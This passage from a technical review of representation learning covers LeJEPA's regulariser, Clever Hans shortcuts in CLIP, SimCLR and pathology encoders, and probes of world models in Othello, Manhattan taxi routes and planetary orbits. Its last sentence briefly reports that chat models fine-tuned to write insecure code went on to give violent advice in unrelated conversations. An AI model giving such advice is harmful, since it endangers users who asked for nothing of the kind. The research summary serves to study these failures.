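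LeJEPA enforces this shape with a term called SIGReg:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathbb{A}} T\left(\{a \cdot f(x_n)\}_{n=1}^{N}\right)$$

Each $a$ in the set $\mathbb{A}$ is a direction in the embedding space. The method projects all embeddings onto that direction, which gives one number per image, and the test $T$ measures how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution. If the projection onto every direction is standard normal, the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. The rest of the loss pulls the views of an image towards a common vector. The method needs no teacher network or stop-gradient, because collapsed embeddings would fail the test.

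Balestriero and LeCun report that the method worked with more than 60 architectures, including one with 1.8 billion parameters, and matched the accuracy of the best existing methods. These results are good evidence that the method prevents collapse without the usual tricks, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation of why the representations are good, because high average accuracy doesn't show that the representations reached the ideal distribution.

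In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) report that LeJEPA's features do not form an isotropic Gaussian in practice, even though one part of its loss, SIGReg, pushes them towards one. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the other part of the loss, which pulls views of the same image together, makes length and direction depend on each other. Das and Chaudhari conclude that the two parts conflict. They replaced SIGReg with a term that controls the distributions of length and direction without requiring independence, and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-1k in 4.7 times fewer epochs. Exact isotropy is therefore not necessary for that accuracy, although a fairly even spread may still be useful.

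An even spread also doesn't determine what the vectors represent. For example, in Sobal and colleagues' solution for videos with fixed noise, the encoder copies the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the vectors form an exact isotropic Gaussian and are identical in every frame of a video. This minimises both parts of LeJEPA's loss, even though the representation contains nothing about the moving dot. This is a deduction from the form of the loss, and a trained network might not find that solution. But SIGReg can't rule it out, because it tests only the distribution of the vectors. Ruling it out requires training pairs in which the background changes and the object stays recognisable, or a prediction task that can't be solved from the background.

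## Faults found in image encoders already in use

The tests with planted digits, dots and random bits show what can go wrong in principle. Audits have found similar faults in encoders that hospitals, factories and researchers already build on. These faults are often called Clever Hans effects, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to solve arithmetic problems. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression.

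A model shows a Clever Hans effect if it gives the right answer for a wrong reason. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied the effect in supervised models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, extended the idea to encoders. An encoder produces vectors rather than answers, so it shows the effect if it gives similar vectors to two inputs that belong together for some task, but does so because of a feature irrelevant to that task. For example, the X-rays of two COVID patients may have similar vectors because both images have letters printed on them.

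Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on letters printed on the images, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. If the letters correlate with the disease in both sets, the classifier will pass the test, but it will start to fail when a new hospital prints different letters or none.

Many tasks can inherit the fault because a linear classifier works with the encoder's similarities. Its weights are usually a weighted sum of the training images' vectors, so its score for a new image $x$ is

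$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Phi(x_i)\cdot\Phi(x) + \theta$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder, $x_i$ are the labelled images, and training the classifier sets the numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\theta$. If letters account for most of the similarity between images, they can affect every classifier built on the encoder, whatever its labels are. The $\alpha_i$ can cancel their influence, but only if the labelled set has enough examples where the letters point the wrong way.

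### Tracing a similarity back to image regions

To find out why an encoder gives two images similar vectors, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced. It splits the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$ into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each image. It starts at the encoder's output and works back to the pixels. If $R_{cd}$ is the contribution of neuron $c$ (for the first image) and neuron $d$ (for the second), the contribution of neurons $a$ and $b$ in the layer below is

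$$R_{ab} = \sum_{c,d} \left(\frac{z_{ac}}{\sum_i z_{ic}}\right)\left(\frac{z'_{bd}}{\sum_i z'_{id}}\right) R_{cd}$$

where $z_{ac}$ is how much neuron $a$ adds to the input of neuron $c$ in the first image, and $z'_{bd}$ is how much $b$ adds to the input of $d$ in the second. Each fraction is a share of one neuron's input, and these shares add up to 1, so each step redistributes the similarity without changing the total.

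Tracking every pair of neurons would take far too much computation, but there is an equivalent shortcut. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method that splits a single output among the pixels in the same proportional way. One can apply it to each number $\Phi_k$ in the two vectors and combine the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

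The symbol $\otimes$ means that each region's score in one image is multiplied by each region's score in the other.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers. For each of two photographs of anglers, the first number is 3 and comes entirely from the angler's face, while the second is 1 and comes entirely from the fish. Their similarity is the dot product, $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. BiLRP attributes 9 of the 10 to the pair of faces and 1 to the pair of fish, so the photographs score as similar mostly because both show a person.

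*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that LRP essentially replaces the network's computations with linear approximations, so the contributions depend on how good those approximations are. Kauffmann and colleagues used ResNet-50 encoders throughout. Transformers need their own propagation rules, which *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) provides. A large contribution also doesn't prove that a classifier will rely on the feature. If every photograph had the same logo, the logo would raise all similarities equally and couldn't influence the choice of class. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore followed up BiLRP's findings by measuring accuracy on selected or altered images.

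The numbers below are from the 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), has the same main conclusions.

### COVID X-rays from two collections

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to its vectors to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, and researchers often combined a small new collection with a large older one. Kauffmann and colleagues imitated this by combining X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, none of which could show COVID-19, with a GitHub collection that had both positive and negative cases.

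The classifier's accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID, was 88.6%. It classified all the NIH images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID in 40% of the GitHub patients who didn't have it. BiLRP showed that the similarity between COVID-positive images came from text printed on them. LRP helped to explain the false alarms. The classifier treated marks in the upper right corner, typical of NIH images, as evidence against COVID. The negative GitHub images had different marks, which the classifier didn't treat as evidence against COVID.

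The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could reach a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test set just by telling GitHub images from NIH images. All 70 positive images came from GitHub, and 45 of the 70 negative images came from the NIH, so such a classifier would get all the positives and 45 of the negatives right.

It's hard to know how much of this comes from the encoder. All 272 positive training images came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH, so training on these labels alone would lead any classifier towards telling the collections apart. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't compare PubMedCLIP with another encoder on this task or fit a classifier to the GitHub images alone, which would have helped separate the two causes. The 40% figure represents 10 of only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to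 60%.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general-purpose encoders (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) and a supervised network with the same architecture. They fitted linear classifiers for two groups of ImageNet classes, eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks by a text logo in the lower left corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck. To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs of trucks. For the fish, all three encoders responded to the people holding them. CLIP focused on faces, and the other two on bodies. Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to separate photographs with and without people, and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped to predict the species.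 These are the accuracies:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo result is convincing because the added logo was the only change. It lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points and barely affected the other encoders. It also produced the expected kind of error. Trucks classified as garbage trucks made up 55% of CLIP's mistakes on these images, but less than 15% of the mistakes made by each of the other encoders.

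The fish results are more mixed. Barlow Twins does worse when people are present, at 75.6% compared with 81.1%. SimCLR's accuracy also drops, from 82.2% to 78.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this drop to the people, but SimCLR's accuracy is just as low on photographs without any. CLIP and the supervised network are slightly more accurate when people are present. So BiLRP correctly identified what CLIP's similarities depended on, but this dependence didn't make CLIP worse at classifying photographs of fish with people in them.

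The errors suggest that people in the photographs misled SimCLR as well as Barlow Twins. On photographs with people, over 70% of each encoder's errors assigned the fish to one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for the supervised network. Kauffmann and colleagues say that the encoders suppress the features of the fish. But Barlow Twins' accuracy of 75.6% among sixteen species suggests that it still represents much of what distinguishes them, so these features seem to be outweighed rather than absent.

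### Repairing the encoder

A repair to the classifier helps with one task, and engineers have to repeat it for the next. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore changed CLIP itself. They found the feature maps (grids of neuron outputs) in an early layer that responded most to text and removed them. This table gives the accuracy on trucks:

| Feature maps removed | Original photographs | With added logo |
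|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps eliminated nearly all the damage from the logo without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. Removing twenty lowered both accuracies by about four points compared with removing ten, so some of the additional maps must have helped to recognise trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues report this repair only for the truck task. CLIP's sensitivity to text would be useful for classifying shop signs or book covers, so the same repair could reduce accuracy on those tasks.

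Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired D2Neighbors, a system for finding manufacturing defects that had become less accurate when its input images improved. It compares a photograph of a product with photographs of intact ones, pixel by pixel, and reports a defect if even the closest matches are too different. On five types of product, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out fine noise, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

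Part of every anomaly score had come from background noise. Without the noise, the scores dropped, and many defects no longer scored high enough to be detected. Blurring all the images before training and testing raised the F1 score to 0.93 under the new conditions. PatchCore, a more sophisticated method that compares vectors from a pretrained network, had a milder form of the same problem. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and blurring raised it to 0.96.

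### Hospital signatures in pathology

The most extensive audits are of pathology encoders, which turn images of small patches of a microscope slide into vectors. Doctors could use classifiers built on these vectors to find tumours or identify types of cancer. But hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so each hospital's images have distinctive features unrelated to the disease.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine histopathology encoders. On lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, a linear probe identified almost perfectly which hospital a patch came from. On lung cancer slides from five sources, the probe's accuracy was above 90% for most encoders. Adjusting the colours of all patches to a common standard is a popular remedy, but for most encoders it still left accuracy above 97% on the lymph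 node slides and above 80% on the lung cancer slides.

A signature in the vectors can do harm only if tumour classifiers use it. To test this, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes on 30,000 patches of tumour and normal tissue, varying the share of tumours from each of the two Dutch hospitals. In the test set, all tumours came from one hospital and all normal tissue from the other. Accuracy exceeded 90% when the training patches were balanced, but fell below the 50% expected from guessing when the training set had exactly the opposite arrangement to the test set.

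In that extreme case, the training labels fit "tumour" and "hospital" equally well, so they could not determine which one a probe learned. In a more realistic training set, five out of six tumour patches came from one hospital and five out of six normal patches came from the other. Accuracy still dropped noticeably, although one patch in six contradicted the shortcut. Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more stable here than older ones, even though their vectors made the hospital easier to identify. A probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the hospital signature does.

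de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, instead measured which feature dominates the similarities. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours. Their robustness index is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

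with both numbers added up over all patches. Of the ten publicly available pathology encoders they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

The index compares two influences but doesn't measure how strong either is. In this dataset, the cancer types and the centres have the same distribution of sizes, so an encoder that gave every patch a random vector would also score about 1.

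Their analysis of the errors is more direct evidence of harm. A nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies a patch when too many of its neighbours have a different cancer type. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so if the centre had no influence, a fifth of these misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Logistic regression also tended to fail on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre, even though a linear classifier can learn to ignore a direction in the representation and a nearest-neighbour classifier can't.

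### The newest pathology encoders

The two groups then worked together on a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 20 encoders and found weaknesses in all of them. Probes identified a patch's medical centre with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

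The differences between encoders seem to be stable across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 encoders with a different measure and found that rankings on different datasets had a correlation of about 0.90.

Doctors usually need a diagnosis for a whole slide, which may contain thousands of patches. Combining the patches could average out errors, but every patch on a slide carries the same hospital's signature. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six encoders, including recent ones such as UNI-2 and H-Optimus-1, on skin, breast and lung cancer slides. For each task, they used slides from two centres and varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training set from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of slides per class and centre, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of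 each class comes from its usual centre. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were always uncorrelated.

Accuracy fell as the correlation rose for nearly every encoder and dataset. Carretero and colleagues score each encoder by its average accuracy over the whole range of correlations (the area under the accuracy curve). With the better of two methods for combining patches, CONCH scored 85.0 on average and KEEP 76.5, while the other four ranged from 67.3 to 72.2. This score mixes robustness with general accuracy, because a classifier with a constant accuracy of 70% scores the same as one that falls steadily from 90% to 50%. But CONCH and KEEP also remained accurate at high correlations on the breast cancer slides, where most others deteriorated.

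Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the signature with ComBat, a statistical method that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the vectors and reverses the change. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and method. De Jong and colleagues had suspected that such corrections would work poorly because the directions for the centre and the disease overlap. If they do, the features are entangled, and removing one damages the other. The results fit this explanation but are not a direct test of it.

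### Is the training method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in encoders are due more to the training method than to the data. Their main evidence is that different encoders fail differently on the same images, in ways that match their training tasks. Text in a photograph often helps to find the right caption, so CLIP's training rewards using it. A person in the middle of a photograph usually remains in view after cropping, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match two views by the person alone.

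The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the encoders' pretraining data may also have differed. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the web. Kauffmann and colleagues downloaded the SimCLR and Barlow Twins weights from a public library, and they don't specify in their preprint which images those encoders were trained on. The supervised network focused on the fish itself, but it had an unfair advantage because it was pretrained with ImageNet labels, which include these species.

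The explanations also depend on the data. Logos help CLIP only if captions tend to mention the text in the logos, and people help SimCLR only if they often stand in the middle of the picture. In the augmentation graph, each edge weight depends on the photographs and the augmentations. We can therefore ask how much a particular change to either would help, but there may be no general answer to which contributes more to the faults.

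Experiments that change one factor at a time show that data and augmentations both matter. In the tests on camera traces, Stojnić and colleagues strengthened the shortcut by changing only the data, and Ramos and colleagues weakened it by adding augmentations. Better data would probably help a lot with the COVID X-rays. In Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, a researcher who studied such detectors says that collecting better data had "a very sizable impact".

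Pathology encoders give another reason to doubt that the training method alone determines whether an encoder relies on spurious features. CONCH and KEEP, the most robust encoders in Carretero and colleagues' study, learned from images and text, and PathoROB also found that this kind of training helped. Yet CLIP, which also learned from images and text, relied on logos, and encoders like it were the most sensitive to camera traces. This may be because pathology captions describe the tissue and rarely mention the scanner or the stain's exact shade, whereas web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture. If so, the same training objective would strengthen the core feature in pathology encoders and a spurious one in CLIP.

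The amount and variety of data may also matter. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the size of an encoder's training set and its robustness across the 20 encoders. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that the diversity of the slides matters more than their number, though for accuracy on clinical tasks rather than robustness to differences between hospitals. Both findings come from comparing finished encoders, which differ in architecture and training method as well as data. Training one method on several datasets, and several methods on one dataset, would separate these effects.

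## Accurate prediction with the wrong internal structure

An image encoder can pass ordinary tests while matching images for the wrong reason, and sequence models have a similar problem. A model that predicts the next item of a sequence almost perfectly may have recovered the process that produced the sequence, or it may rely on rules that only work for familiar sequences. Researchers study this with board games, street maps and planetary orbits, because they know exactly how the sequences in these domains are produced.

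At each point, such a process has a state that determines what can come next, such as the arrangement of discs on a board. Recovering the process can mean three different things:

- The state is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the model's internal vectors.
- The state is *used* if the model's predictions depend on it, so that changing the state inside the model changes the predictions to match.
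- The state *guides new learning* if the model, after a little training on a new task, gives similar answers to inputs in similar states.

A model can predict accurately without having learned the structure of the process behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) prove that if a process has finitely many states, a model that always allows exactly the right next items has recovered that structure. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered none of it. In their example, players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the grid, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because a column only becomes illegal once it is full.

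### The board inside a model of Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training set left out games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

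A nonlinear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour. Let $m$ be $+1$ for that player's discs and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black moves and $-1$ when white does. A disc's colour is then the product $m \cdot t$ ($+1$ for black, $-1$ for white), which no linear function of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was 99.6% accurate.

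To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered its internal vectors mid-computation until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model wasn't just recalling familiar positions. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

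The model doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in this half of the game, which suggests that several mechanisms work in parallel. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several other language models and also concludes in favour of an internal board.

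### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained three transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination, and then the direction of every turn, such as north or southwest. The first model trained on the shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

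A stricter test uses an idea from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If two taxis have reached the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, every route open to one is open to the other. For two histories that lead to the same state, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations in which the model gave every turn a probability of at least 1% after the first history. They then checked whether every turn also met that threshold after the second history, and counted a single exception as a failure.

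For the detour test, they let the model choose a route but sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows how often the models passed each test:

| Training routes | Intersection readable by a linear probe | Same state recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | Detour chance 10% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
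| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-path routes average roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include one. Validity fell by 30 points, so most routes with a detour seem to have failed. The current intersection could be decoded from these models, but they didn't use that information consistently enough to find a new route from there.

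The training routes probably explain much of the difference. Shortest paths never include a recovery from a wrong turn, whereas random walks include all kinds of turns. The random-walk model also had more parameters and far more training data than the shortest-path model. But the model trained with traffic still failed, even though it had as many parameters as the random-walk model and over ten times as many training routes as the shortest-path model.

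The random-walk model's 50% score is better than it looks. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 turns, a model with one disagreement in every 2,000 turns would fail about half the time. The model passed every comparison on single next turns.

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the model's routes imply. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when the model made an impossible turn. The resulting map had streets that pointed east but were labelled northwest, and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes as often as the model made them, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't random. Yet this model coped best with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile.

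The same tests gave opposite results for Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The one trained on random games treated equivalent histories as equivalent 98% of the time and almost always played legally after detours. The one trained on championship games never treated them as equivalent, and with a 10% chance of a detour per move, only 5% of its games remained legal. A model of expert play may give legal but bad moves a very low probability, which could explain part of its low score on equivalent histories but not its illegal moves after detours.

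### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

Kepler used the shapes of planets' orbits to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and also let people calculate other quantities, such as the force on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

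To find out whether Newtonian mechanics also guides the model's learning of new tasks, they developed the *inductive bias probe*. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data fit many. The probe works as follows:

1. Specify the state. For orbits it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and every dataset used a different linear function of the state.
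3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Give all copies the same new inputs, and measure how similar the predictions for each pair of inputs are across the copies.
5. Compare these similarities with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same labels.

The probe tests whether the pairs of inputs that the model answers similarly are the same pairs that the oracle answers similarly. It doesn't score the new predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit 100 examples. The transformer often differed from the oracle, making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

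Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions on five samples of solar systems. Newton's law and two of the five formulas are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Newton:}\quad & F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}\\
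\text{one sample:}\quad & F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\\
\text{another sample:}\quad & F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The transformer is unlikely to compute nested cosines, and the formulas mainly show that its predictions didn't follow one simple law. With an oracle that received the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

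That comparison favours the oracle, because it receives the masses. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the transformer can't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two labelled points from each test system, which in principle let it work out the scale of the forces. The missing mass probably doesn't explain the whole failure. For our own solar system, they removed the effect of the mass by rescaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and the predictions were still poor. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to produce Newton's law.

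They ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were advanced reasoning models in mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the force values, and had to predict the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

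### Would a different setup recover Newton's law?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the prediction task. One problem is how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins are neighbours. In the trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't calculate a force without accurate distances. But later layers could encode the coordinates more accurately in a nonlinear form, and the model's accurate predictions suggest that it had precise information about position somewhere.

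Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions, which taught the models to correct small errors. The models predicted orbits well, but their internal structure depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

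The equation of motion explains why two positions favour the force. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_i}{\lVert \vec r_i \rVert^3}$$

where $\vec r_i$ is the planet's current position relative to the sun, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A model that receives only two positions has to calculate something like this last term. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. The models with longer histories were also more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

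The reply shows that generic transformers can represent the force, not that they would use it for new tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the force was readable, in an easier setting with the sun's mass fixed. They suggest that a model based on forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Applying the inductive bias probe to the two kinds of model would be a good test of this.

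### When a model uses a state but doesn't learn by it

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello models trained on 20 million games, and the results help to reconcile the two lines of research. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on small sets of labelled games, and measured two probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R &= P\left(\hat y(x) = \hat y(x') \mid \text{same board}\right)\\
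D &= P\left(\hat y(x) \ne \hat y(x') \mid \text{different boards}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two sequences of moves and $\hat y$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction. They rescaled both so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $D$. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure pretraining didn't help.

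The transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, with a $D$ of 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the others. The contexture theory suggests a reason, because it treats two texts as similar when the same tokens are likely to follow them. The board can then be readable, and the model can use it to find legal moves, even though features that summarise those moves have more influence on what it learns from a few labels. In the terms used for the bird photographs, the full board would be outweighed rather than absent. This explanation fits the results, but these experiments did not test it directly.

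The scores may also understate what pretraining contributes. A model that represents each square separately would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, and with random labels this lowers $D$. Such pairs were common in the test because all its games were different orders of moves leading to the same board. Pretraining helped a lot on more natural tasks. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at judging which player had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at judging which half of the board held more of black's discs.

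The Othello and orbit results are therefore compatible. Li, Nanda and their colleagues showed that the board state can be read from a model's activations and that the model uses it for the task it was trained on. The orbit experiments tested what a model does when it has to learn a new task. A model that uses a readable state for its original task won't necessarily use it for a new one, and the Manhattan models show that a model may not use such a state reliably even for the original task.

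### The same image from two different networks

Two networks can also produce identical outputs for every input and still be organised differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel shows its complete behaviour. Researchers can also draw each internal neuron's output as an image to see how the network builds the picture.

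One of these images, a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which images evolved through an open-ended search rather than towards a fixed target. The evolved networks started small and gradually gained neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted them into ordinary layered networks without changing what they compute. They then trained networks to produce the same images using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

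The evolved networks tended to build an image from regular, reusable parts, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms when one would do. It is entangled if the network ties together features that should be independent, such as a bird and its background. For example, an image generator might be unable to change a person's hair colour without also changing the foliage behind them.

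They showed the practical difference by varying individual weights and observing how the image changed. In networks closer to the unified organisation, these changes were much better at varying the underlying concepts of the image. This matters for later training, which also changes weights. If small changes preserve the regularities in an image, further training can build on those regularities, but if small changes break them, the network may have to learn them again.

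The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the evolved networks also had a different history, with many earlier images and an architecture that grew over time. Kumar and colleagues say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem, and that evolution towards a fixed target may also produce it.

Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* extends the idea to large models, including language models. If a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, for instance, improving one might not improve the other. The different force laws in the orbit experiment would be consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it, because Vafa and colleagues inferred them from the network's predictions rather than its internal mechanisms. The hypothesis remains a conjecture for large models. Nobody can display such a model's behaviour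 on every input as a single image, and even if representations become more alike as models grow, the models could share the same fractures.

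## How fine-tuning a language model follows the structure learned in pretraining

Many networks can fit the same small fine-tuning set, so it matters a great deal which one training produces. When researchers fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code, the models then gave violent advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

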